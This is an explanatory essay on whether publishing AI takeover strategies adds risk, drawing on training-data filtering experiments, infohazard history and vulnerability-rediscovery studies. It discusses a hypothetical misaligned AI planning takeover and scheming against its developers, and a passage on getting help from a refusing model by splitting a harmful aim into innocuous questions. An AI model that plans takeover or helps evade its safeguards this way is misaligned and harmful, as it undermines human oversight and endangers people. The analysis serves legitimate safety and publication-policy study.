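An AI that produces nine wrong proofs for every right one can use a proof checker to discard the wrong ones, and nobody outside needs to know about them. Developers can also train a model on huge numbers of problems that a computer can mark reliably. Neither method works for a plan that depends on how officials, employees or voters will behave.

As an invented example of how unreliable feedback affects a search, suppose an AI has 100 candidate plans, 10 of which would work. Its test passes 80% of the working plans but also 20% of the others. The table shows what remains if the AI keeps only the plans that pass every round of testing.

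| Rounds of testing | Working plans left | Failing plans left | Chance that a remaining plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 88% |

A perfect checker would leave only the 10 working plans after one round. With the unreliable test, the AI needs three rounds to be reasonably confident, and by then it has discarded about half of its good plans. The calculation also assumes that the rounds are independent, but an official who has received one strange request will treat the second one differently.

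An AI could avoid these trials by simulating the people involved, but its plan would then be only as good as the simulation. A high score in testing can mislead. According to tokenfeed's *claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak AI can teach a stronger one, using a server that scored their attempts. In five days they beat a human team and got nearly full marks, but when Anthropic tried the winning method on a model it actually used, there was no statistically significant improvement. This was one method from an older model, so it can't establish a general rule, but a takeover plan tuned against simulated officials could fail in the same way.

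Games and business experiments don't fill the gap yet. A run of *Slay the Spire* ends in a clear win or loss, and the player can start again at once. Mollick's experiment with Fable 5.2 came closer to real strategy, but he stopped it before the business could succeed or fail, so it tested only whether the plan appealed to an expert.

Proofs and plans differ less when the hardest step of the plan is technical. An AI looking for a software flaw can test its ideas on a private copy of the software, which is nearly as good as having a proof checker. The mathematical results are therefore a good reason to expect capable systems to find such flaws without reading about them. They are a much weaker reason to expect systems to devise the researcher's strategy unaided, because it depends on something she noticed about how an institution works in practice.

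## What happens when knowledge is withheld from a model's training?

The model usually learns part of the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data. It still falls behind models trained on the withheld material, but it catches up quickly if it gets that material later. AI developers can deliberately withhold knowledge through data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the training text.

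Filtering training data is the nearest thing to an experimental test of the argument. If an AI able to use some knowledge would work it out anyway, removing that knowledge from its training should make little difference once its general ability is high enough. Researchers can check this by training two models that differ only in whether they saw the material. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that AI can go beyond the written record, but there was no otherwise identical model trained on the answers for comparison.

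### Chess without check

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld one skill at a time from models of chess, the board game Othello, molecular notation, nested brackets and web text. Their fullest results come from chess, where they trained models on records of online games to predict each next move. A player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must make a move that ends the attack. This happens on about 7% of boards, and the researchers switched off the training signal on those boards alone. The replies to check stayed in the games the model read, but it was never trained to predict them.

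A model that is better at chess generally will probably handle check better too, so Marosi and Antal compared models that made equally large errors in predicting all the other moves. They call this error the background loss, and it falls as a model improves.

They then looked at which legal reply the model rated highest in positions with at least two. A model with 64 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) and no training on check picked the move the player had made in 64% of these positions. A fully trained model did so in 68%, and chance would have given 30%. So the model could tell a good reply from a poor one almost as well as if nothing had been withheld.

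But although it otherwise played decently, it put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check when it could choose from all moves, compared with 2% for the fully trained model.

This model had seen how people respond to check, but Marosi and Antal also trained models on games without any checks, and the results were similar. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's move first among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models.

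A harder test used pairs of boards with the same two candidate moves, where the move that was legal on one board was illegal on the other. A model that ignored the position would never get both boards right. The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and the largest, with 163 million, did so in 78%. Fully trained models scored 93–97%. The argument predicts this improvement with size, but the researchers trained only one such model at each size.

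The result was much starker for molecules. In the notation used, a pair of matching digits marks where a ring of atoms opens and closes. A model with no training signal for the closing digit gave it a probability of 0.0004 and wrote another atom instead. When the researchers restored the signal, the probability rose to 0.36 after two training steps, which covered about 65,000 characters of notation. The model had evidently already learned a lot about rings, although its general progress had done almost nothing to help it close them before the signal was restored.

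A model's score on a withheld skill is a poor guide to how close it is to having the skill. Marosi and Antal took models that scored near the bottom and tried to predict which of any two would need less data to learn the skill. Ranking the models by score put 53% of pairs in the right order, barely better than chance. Ranking them by a measure based on their general progress got 85% right. If the same is true of planning, an AI that can't produce any version of the researcher's strategy might need very little help to do so.

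### How much does a filter have to catch?

Marosi and Antal also varied the share of check examples that kept their training signal. If *f* is that share, a simple formula gives the odds that the model plays a legal reply and not one that leaves its king in danger:

odds = *f* × (odds with full training) + (1 − *f*) × (odds with no training)

The formula predicted the chess results closely with no adjustment. It also worked for knowledge of capital cities in models with 7 billion parameters, but for the other skills it needed an extra number fitted to the data.

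The table applies the formula to the chess models early and late in training. Each figure is a percentage of a fully trained model's odds at the same stage.

| Share of check examples kept | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 30% | 39% | 31% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

At the late stage, keeping a tenth of the examples gives a model about eight times the odds it would have with none, so a filter that misses some of its target is much weaker than a perfect one. An early example is OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on English web pages but learned some basic French from the occasional French sentences quoted in them (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*).

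Takeover scenarios would be hard to filter out of training data completely, because they also appear in film reviews, interviews, jokes and encyclopedia entries. But if the researcher doesn't post her strategy and nobody else has written it down, the training data won't contain it.

### Why the gap widens while the cost of closing it falls

In the top row of the table, the model trained without the withheld material fell further behind the fully trained model as both improved. This seems to count against the argument, because the gap should have narrowed if general ability made up for the missing material.

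Rathi and Radford found the same pattern in medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed medical content word by word. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents worked less well, with an effect equal to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The effect of filtering was greater for larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little or nothing in other subjects.

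Yet larger models also needed less medical text, as a share of their original training data, to catch up. This seems to conflict with the widening gap, because it suggests that filtering works worse on more capable models, not better.

Marosi and Antal show that general progress can make a model both lose more when it lacks the relevant examples and learn faster when it gets them. Suppose you give a beginner and an expert the manual for a new programming language. The expert will get far more out of it, so the expert loses more if you withhold it. The expert also needs to read fewer pages to become competent.

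In chess, the most advanced models trained without examples of check learned to handle it with 0.10–0.78% of the data that a new model would need. The figure rises to 3.1–7.5% if you include some preparatory training that contained none of the withheld examples. Each time a model made enough general progress to multiply a fully trained model's odds of success by about 2.7, the data needed to learn the withheld skill fell about tenfold in chess and web text, and fourfold in molecular notation.

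Marosi and Antal tested whether advanced models simply learn any new rule quickly. They made a control rule by scrambling the names of the moves, so that the "correct" answer to each check was the scrambled counterpart of a real reply. New models learned the real and scrambled rules equally fast, to within 6%. Models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. They had therefore learned part of the real rule specifically from ordinary chess.

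This is probably the best support for the argument in any of the filtering studies. It suggests that learning about the world in general brings a model closer to truths nobody has shown it, as well as helping it learn faster.

The same held for capital cities in the 7-billion-parameter models. The researchers withheld the training signal for the capitals, then restored it at six stages of training. From the three latest stages, one model reached a modest target with 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the data a new model would need, and a second model needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. Neither model reached the target from any of the three earlier stages. From the final stage, learning a scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as much data as learning the real list.

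Models recovered knowledge of whole subjects in a similar way. A model that had seen only 3% of the usual text about Rust, a programming language, predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. Further training closed half the gap, using 2.1% of the training that the unfiltered model had needed to reach that accuracy. The share of its programs that compiled, meaning that the computer accepted them as valid code, also rose from 18% to 37% with further training, close to the unfiltered model's 41%.

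Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found an exception to the second trend in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, withholding those from viruses. As elsewhere, the gap widened with model size. But contrary to Rathi and Radford's finding, the larger models needed a bigger share of their training data to close it. They learned more from each step, but not enough to make up for the wider gap. Closing it still cost little, at under $80 of computing for the largest model.

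Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers calculate the share. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while studies of ordinary text usually give larger models more. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The smallest model caught up on medical text after about 130,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read) and the largest after about 100,000. That is a small improvement in absolute terms, but the largest model had trained on nine times as much text, so the tokens needed to catch up fell about twelvefold as a share of training.

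### Does general ability make up for missing facts?

Increasing a model's size makes up for some of the withheld knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues' protein study measured this unusually directly, by testing how well models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 60%. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much. The filtered models still got better at viral proteins, but the unfiltered ones improved faster, so the gap widened.

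When the researchers withheld data on only some families of viruses, the models' performance dropped mostly on those families. The models didn't readily infer what they were missing from what they had learned about the other families.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found little sign that general ability makes up for missing knowledge in another area of biology. They removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of all documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that didn't let them compare a list of possible answers, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge. The models also resisted relearning the subject over 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens.

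That looks very different from the quick recoveries in chess and Rust, but the experiments used different proportions of additional data and different tests. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens was only 0.055% of these models' original training data, while their own Rust model received far more in proportion. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as caught up when it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, which is probably easier than answering specialist questions correctly.

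The size of the deficit seems to depend on whether the model can infer the missing knowledge from the rest. A chess player who understands how pieces move and why kings avoid danger already knows most of what they need to handle check. But knowing about other proteins doesn't let you infer the peculiarities of a virus family you have never seen. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge that comes from a few documents than on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can display without any particular knowledge.

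The researcher's strategy probably contains both kinds of knowledge. Any part that combines familiar facts about institutions in a new way resembles the rule about check, and a model could work out much of it from ordinary text. A part that depends on something she discovered about how one type of institution works is more like the missing virus family.

For the first kind, removing the strategy itself leaves most of its ingredients in the training data. Marosi and Antal tested this by also withholding related chess positions, where the king was not yet in check but a careless move would expose it. The rest of the games then contributed 63% less to the skill, compared with 19% or 33% less when random groups of positions were removed. To do the same for takeover strategies, a developer would have to remove much of what people have written about politics, organisations and computer security.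 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with hacking, where knowledge used for attack is closely tied to knowledge used for defence.

Models can also infer a fact that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. The puzzle had a clear answer and many clues. It was still an open question in August 2026 whether models piece together dangerous abilities from harmless text in realistic conditions, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

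### Delaying a capability and preventing it

Filtering training data delays a capability if the model would eventually gain it through general progress, and prevents it if no amount of general progress would be enough. A delay is compatible with the argument that a capable misaligned AI would devise a published strategy anyway, as long as the delay ends before the AI can carry out the strategy. Prevention would refute the argument for that strategy, because the AI could never devise it unaided.

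When Marosi and Antal removed 90% of the check examples, learning was clearly delayed. The models reached the same standard as fully trained ones, but only after making more progress on the rest of chess. The extra progress was about the same for models of 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters, so the delay in small models predicted the delay in larger ones.

When a model sees none of the examples, it is harder to say whether withholding them prevents learning or only delays it. After researchers restored the training signal, the chess models still fell short of the standard, and nobody knows whether they would have reached it with much longer training. Withholding clearly prevents a model from learning a random padlock combination that nobody has written down. Most knowledge probably falls between that case and the rule about check.

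Even a delay can last years. Suppose, for illustration, that developers used five times as much computing power for their largest training runs each year. A 7,000-fold slowdown, like the one in Rathi and Radford's largest model, would then mean a delay of about five and a half years, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean about two. These figures can't safely be applied to today's leading models, which are far larger. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

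These results support the argument's claim that general ability substitutes for specific reading. But it does so slowly, and a model that has read the material can stay well ahead for a long time. Proponents of the argument tend to conflate whether ability substitutes for reading with how quickly it does. None of the experiments shows where the execution threshold lies, so they can't establish whether an AI would devise a strategy before it could carry one out.

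### What if the model reads the material later?

A filtered model can often use withheld information when somebody provides it, without further training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked them in two ways. In the "closed-book" version, the models had to rely on what they had learned. In the "open-book" version, they also received the summary, which contained the answer, and the filtered models did well.

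These questions were easy for anyone who had the summary, so the test shows only that the models could read and apply a short passage. A takeover strategy would demand much more than that. Still, an agent with web access could find the researcher's post even if a developer had removed it from the training text. In that case, filtering is much weaker protection than the researcher not posting it.

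Glarou and Jaggi tried to make the missing knowledge harder to learn later. Besides filtering out medical documents, they regularly trained their models to get worse at predicting some of them. At the largest model size, this raised the amount of medical text needed to catch up from 100,000 tokens (roughly one novel) to 2.09 million (roughly twenty). That is still very little text for a language model, equal to 0.010% of this model's training data.

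A single post is short, so training on it once might not teach a model the strategy. A model can also learn something too narrow from a small amount of material. Marosi and Antal trained one small chess model on about 3,000 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. On new boards with a knight check, the probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. On boards where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. Similarly, an AI that learned one strategy from a post might not be able to adapt it to a different institution.

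Together, the two trends suggest that publication could matter more as models improve, at least for a while. If better models learn more from what they read, their chance of knowing a strategy after it is published may rise before their chance of devising it unaided does. The gap between those chances would shrink only when a model became good enough to find the strategy itself. Proponents usually assume instead that every gain in ability makes publication matter less.

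### Has anyone withheld takeover scenarios?

No published study appears to have removed takeover scenarios from a model's training and then measured how well it plans. All the experiments above tested skills or factual knowledge. A strategy has many steps and no agreed way of scoring it, unlike a reply to check in chess, which is a single move chosen from a definite set of legal ones.

The closest study is by Tice and colleagues. Their filter targeted general discussion of AI as well as hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.3% of the main training data. That must have removed many takeover scenarios, but the team tested only choices between two given actions, not planning.

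Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about how developers test and monitor AI systems, to make models worse at scheming against their developers. They expect their medical results to carry over, but they didn't test this. There is some reason to doubt it, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Medicine is a broad area with its own vocabulary, whereas scheming draws on ordinary knowledge about people and computers, which a filter would have to leave in.

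A harmless version of the missing experiment could use a complicated strategy game. Researchers could remove every mention of one powerful strategy from a model's training text and see whether the model found that strategy or another as good. They could then let the model read a description of it and measure how much its play improved. The experiment would be expensive because the model would have to be capable enough to plan well. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip for each of their models, which were far too small to plan well.

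## Why does the argument fail for many human adversaries?

The argument fails for many human adversaries because people can often follow plans they couldn't have devised. Most people who can bake croissants from a recipe couldn't have invented croissants. Applied to people, the argument's second premise is that anyone able to carry out a strategy could also devise it or a better one. That is false for recipes, and it is often false for crimes too.

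There is some reason to expect that an AI able to carry out a strategy could also devise it, since planning and acting seem to draw on the same abilities. But people get much of their ability to act from their position or money. A bank employee has the keys to the vault because of her job, and a rich fanatic can hire engineers, but neither has to be inventive. People also have little time to search for strategies, so a published hint can help them far more than it helps a fast AI.

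Many takeover scenarios depend on things that only an AI can do, such as running thousands of copies of itself, so a criminal would gain little from reading them. But the researcher's strategy depends on a weakness in a type of institution, which a person could probably exploit too. Her post might be dangerous if a dishonest official read it, even if it made no difference to a superintelligence.

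### Novices, skilled individuals and states

A novice has a motive but no relevant training. A skilled individual, such as a professional hacker or a laboratory scientist, has training or special access. A state can pay teams of specialists for years. The risk that publication adds is a(q − p), where p is the reader's chance of having the strategy without publication, q is the chance with publication, and a is the chance of then using it successfully. This risk is very different for the three adversaries. The numbers in the table are made up.

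| Reader | p | q | a | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Skilled individual | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| State | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The novice learns a lot from the post but can do almost nothing with it. The argument is nearly right about states, which could do a great deal with the strategy but probably had it already. The skilled individual adds the most risk in this example, because he lacks the idea and might well succeed once he has it. About 120 novices would together add as much risk as one skilled individual, but there are far more novices than experts, which is a reason not to ignore them.

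Biologists have had to think about this for longer than AI researchers have. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2019) advises people to consider how much new information would help both good and bad actors. But a single estimate for all bad actors would be misleading, because a finding that a national laboratory would consider routine could be what a graduate working alone was missing.

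### What al-Qaeda learned from its enemies

The best-known evidence that a warning can give people an idea comes from computers bought in Kabul. Pita and Gunaratna (2009), in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, describe how Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two there from a seller who said they had come from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. Fox News reported in *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* that the Journal paid a looter $1,100 for a desktop computer and that US officials confirmed its files were authentic.

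One file was a message to Atef dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. He had been reading about biological weapons, and wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make.

Pita and Gunaratna think he may have meant William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to illustrate the danger of anthrax. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, says instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. In both accounts, al-Qaeda got the idea from public events.

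The memo may still exaggerate how much the group owed to its enemies' warnings. Pita and Gunaratna report that the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction. If so, the warnings probably raised the priority of biological weapons within an existing interest, which would make them an attention hazard. Al-Zawahiri may also have wanted to explain to a colleague why they were starting so late.

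The project went badly. It began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and al-Zawahiri thought the fastest way forward was to find a specialist. The first one, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to get the material he needed and complained about the lack of money, so al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree. When the US-led invasion of Afghanistan forced him out in late 2001, he tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but a colleague's relative refused to help him, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

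Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and better equipment than al-Qaeda, but its attempt to use anthrax in 1993 also failed. So al-Qaeda's case supports only part of the claim that publication helps human adversaries. Al-Qaeda was determined and took the idea from other people's warnings, but it couldn't carry it out, and the claim that such weapons were easy to make was wrong. The same warnings could have done much more harm if they had reached a competent team.

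In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government. If the FBI was right, one skilled person with the right access did what al-Qaeda had failed to do in two years. Ivins worked with anthrax, so he didn't need a television appearance to give him the idea. The argument probably holds for experts in their own field, but fails for equally skilled people whose field has never led them to consider the idea.

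### Are harmful ideas scarce?

In August 2007, the economist Steven Levitt asked readers of his New York Times blog, "If you were a terrorist, how would you attack?" He also suggested an attack of his own, modelled on a real series of attacks from 2002. *New York Times Movie-Plot Threat Contest* (Schneier, 2007) quotes Levitt's argument that posting the answers could be a public service, because their readers would include far more people who fight terrorism than terrorists.

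The post had almost 600 comments by the next afternoon, according to TechNewsWorld's *NYT Blogger Brings Open Source Mindset to War on Terror*. Many readers proposed plots. Others were furious, and one begged the blogger to remove the post, calling it a how-to guide for terrorists.

Levitt defended his post by making the same argument about terrorists instead of AI. He told TechNewsWorld that terrorists spend all day trying to think up plots, so he would be amazed if his post told them anything new. In a follow-up, Freakonomics' *Terrorism, Part II*, he wrote that the number of simple strategies is practically unlimited, and that terrorists would have to be "total idiots" not to have learned from the attacks of 2002.

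Levitt's better point is that many strategies are available, because it doesn't require terrorists to be clever. A group that already has one cheap and well-known option gains little from hearing about another. But Levitt also wrote that six years without a major attack in the United States suggested that terrorists were either incompetent or not really trying to cause terror. If they are incompetent, they are less likely to have already thought of everything his readers could suggest.

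Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, had run a similar contest a year earlier and received 782 comments. Some people emailed him ideas they considered too frightening to post, and others accused him of helping terrorists. Schneier (2006) replied in *The Scariest Terror Threat of All* that both groups wrongly assumed that attacks are easy and that terrorists lack only ideas. Good ideas are "a dime a dozen", he wrote, and "The hard part is execution." Plotters struggle to find willing recruits and coordinate them, and they make mistakes.

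Al-Qaeda's failure with anthrax supports him. His contest is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a large crowd of interested readers can produce hundreds of suggestions in a month. A cell of five people might produce very few. Nobody tested the suggestions, so we don't know how many were good.

Schneier's reply also treats having an idea and carrying it out as separate problems, but a good idea is often one that is easy to carry out. The blog post *Open source training tips for terrorists* (2007) quotes the critic Gabriel Schoenfeld on Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda recruit who was having trouble at a flight school in Minnesota. Schoenfeld thought Moussaoui might have needed only slight prompting to find an easier way to serve the group. This is speculation, but Schneier's reply doesn't cover someone like Moussaoui, whose plan was too difficult for him and who might have managed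 a simpler one.

*When Smart People Have Stupid Ideas* (2007) raises the related objection that gathering known ideas in one place makes them more accessible to people who wouldn't have assembled them. It cites copycat crimes as evidence that methods spread from person to person. These crimes count against Levitt's argument because the methods are usually simple, yet many of the copycats apparently needed an example.

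Most of this dispute was about ideas that anybody could have had. Herbert Strauss, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechNewsWorld about a more serious danger. He said an online exchange of ideas could become risky if somebody revealed a little-known vulnerability and terrorists read about it before the government could respond. Unlike Levitt's suggestion, the researcher's strategy would reveal a vulnerability of this kind.

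### What three physicists could work out

Some people can work out what others want to keep secret. In 1964, Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one using only public sources. A third joined a year later. The exercise became known as the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth" to get the bomb, could do the same.

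The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes the rules. The physicists had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could reveal whether they were on the right track. American law made any weapon design secret as soon as somebody thought of it, so the physicists needed security clearances to work on their own designs.

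The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The physicists chose the harder of two known approaches partly because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results, so it could perhaps have finished sooner. After the final briefing, James Frank, a weapons designer at the laboratory, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion.

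Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, suspects that the bomb the physicists designed would have produced a much smaller explosion than they expected. Censors had removed most of the technical evaluation from the official report. In the fragments that remained, the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the physicists' own, and the reviewers thought the physicists were too confident.

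Records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 give more support to the official view. Frank called the experiment a success when introducing briefings on it, and a State Department notice called the design workable. But Frank helped run the experiment, the notice was based on a briefing, and the detailed evaluation is still secret. The experiment is good evidence that capable outsiders could complete most of a design, but weaker evidence that the design would have worked as intended.

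They were also unusually capable. When somebody asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they couldn't, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the scientists of the Second World War, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research. In Bostrom's terms, they already had the idea and reconstructed much of the data.

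For a state, the argument is nearly right about the design. A government that wants a bomb can find a few excellent physicists, and keeping the design secret might delay it by up to three years. Building the weapon would take far more, since a typical estimate for the facilities was $60 million in 1960s money, and they would need several hundred staff. A government that could pay for all that could easily hire three physicists to design the bomb.

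The premise that anyone who can execute a strategy can devise it is therefore most plausible when execution takes a large organisation, because such an organisation can usually hire people who can devise strategies. It is least plausible when a strategy is cheap and simple to carry out but hard to think of, because many people who could never have devised it could still carry it out. If the researcher's strategy is of this kind, a reader with a suitable job but little imagination might be able to use it soon after reading it.

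The US government still saw a point in secrecy after the experiment. Its reviewers removed even the list of public sources that the physicists had used, though anybody could in principle find those sources again. A list of the useful sources would save the next team from reading the useless ones. The Archive has appealed against some of the deletions, but it accepts that weapon designs deserve special protection.

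### How often do two people find the same thing?

Proponents could reply that somebody else would soon have found the researcher's strategy anyway. Software security provides the best measurements of how often that happens. People search for software flaws that attackers could exploit, for reasons including money, espionage and defence. A zero-day is a flaw with no published fix yet.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to the records of a private group that looked for such flaws. The records covered more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. Other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's collection in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and about 40% over all 14 years.

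*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate in a different kind of record. It examined more than 2,600 flaws, most of them severe, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL security library. For 12.7% of them, at least two separate parties had reported the same flaw. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.4% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL sample contained only 57 flaws.

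Herr and Schneier's first published estimate, in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017), was higher still, with 15–20% of flaws independently rediscovered within a year. Six days later, in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), they admitted that they had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database. Google's automatic testing software had generated many of these duplicates, and in other cases one person had reported the same flaw twice. They then checked the Chrome records by hand and lowered the estimate.

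The remaining difference between the studies comes partly from who was searching. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported flaws to the software's makers. These people often searched the same popular programs, sometimes with the same tools, so they were likely to find the same flaws. RAND's group kept its flaws secret and may have looked for different kinds from those that public researchers report. Ablon and Bogart also note that automatic testing often finds different flaws from those people find by reading the code.

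The studies also counted different events. RAND counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so its figure would miss a rival group that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived between the first report and the public announcement, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. Both studies therefore missed some rediscoveries, and the true rates were probably higher.

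RAND's 5.76% also depends on the method of calculation. It is the median of the yearly figures for the group's whole collection, including flaws whose status was unknown. Ablon and Bogart also studied 127 flaws that were known to be either still secret or public, and estimated that such a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. If the risk of disclosure is constant, as they assumed for that estimate, about 13% of these flaws would become public within a year. That is close to the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found, although excluding the flaws of unknown status raises the 13% figure.

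Whichever figure you use, other people failed to report most of these flaws within a year, even though skilled searchers had strong incentives to look. So "somebody would have found it anyway" is a poor reason to assume that publishing a particular discovery is harmless, at least over a period of months. There are exceptions, such as Heartbleed, a serious flaw that went unnoticed for years before two teams independently found it within a few days of each other.

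These rates test only the strong claim that others would find this exact flaw. A searcher who misses one flaw may find another that works just as well. Ablon and Bogart think a low rate of rediscovery could mean either that flaws are very hard to find or that there are very many of them. If there are many, withholding one does little to stop a skilled attacker. They also write that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, which supports Levitt's view that attackers have plenty of options. Both studies also predate AI systems that are good at finding flaws, so rediscovery is probably more common now.

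Finding a software flaw was usually harder than using it, at least for professionals. In RAND's data, the median time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit was 22 days, and people in the business said finding a flaw generally takes longer. So Schneier's rule that ideas are easy and execution is hard doesn't hold everywhere. In software, a skilled person can often exploit a weakness within a month of learning about it, but might never have found it without help.

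### When information is not the bottleneck

Laboratory work seems closer to Schneier's rule. In a randomised trial of 153 novices working on biology tasks in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues, February 2026).

A chatbot will explain a procedure as many times as you ask. If the novices had mainly lacked explanations, the models should have made an obvious difference. Some of what they lacked was probably skill that comes only from practice, such as handling equipment confidently or noticing that a sample looks wrong. In the 1960s, Frank made a similar point about nuclear weapons. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would consider understanding much harder to pass on.

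Information may still help novices. The trial found no significant difference, but a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The researchers also gave the novices their tasks, so the trial didn't test whether a published strategy helps people choose what to attempt, which may be its main use.

It also has little bearing on strategies that need no laboratory. Somebody who works in the kind of institution the researcher studied may already know its procedures and the people who run them, and could be missing only the idea.

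### People who use AI

A person with a harmful goal who can't devise a strategy could ask a capable model for one, much as Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for a business. If the model cooperated, that person would have little need for the researcher's post, and the argument would apply to the person and model together almost as well as it applies to the model alone.

However, developers train their models to refuse such requests. Suppose a model would find the researcher's strategy 80% of the time if it tried, but it answers only one harmful request in 20. The person then has a 4% chance of getting the strategy from the model. If the researcher's post raised the person's chance of learning the strategy to 90%, it would add 86 percentage points. If the person instead used a weaker open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and that model found the strategy half the time, the post would add only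 40 points.

Refusals therefore make withholding a strategy more valuable, and a refusal achieves little if the strategy is already on a forum. The protection that refusals provide will probably weaken as open-weight models catch up with today's closed ones. A model with no effective guards may soon be able to devise a strategy that a well-guarded model can devise today.

A post can also make it easier to get help from a model that does refuse. Without the post, a person has to ask an open question about how to do harm, and the model or the company that runs it may recognise the purpose. Someone who has the post can instead ask a series of questions about how an institution works, none of which looks suspicious. The model then only has to apply a text it is given, not devise a strategy, and even the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could do that.

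The person also has to choose among the model's suggestions. A novice given a dozen plans may be unable to tell which would work, and asking the model to choose helps only if its judgement is good. A post by a respected researcher, with evidence that the weakness it describes is real, largely solves that problem. Published strategies can therefore still be useful to people who have AI, particularly those who know too little to judge its suggestions.

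Practical skill matters less when a strategy takes place entirely on computers. An AI agent can then do much of the work as well as the planning, and the person may contribute only the goal and some money. In that case the agent's execution and devising thresholds matter most, and there is almost no difference between a human adversary and an AI one.

Most strategies aimed at institutions need more than ideas. They may require somebody to attend a meeting, sign a document or use the trust of colleagues. An official who already works at the institution can do all of these things and could get ideas from a model, which would struggle to get the same access for itself.

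## What does the argument imply for authors deciding what to publish?

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that publishing a takeover strategy adds no danger from a highly capable AI. An author who accepts the argument still has to ask what other readers could do with the strategy and whether publishing it does any good.

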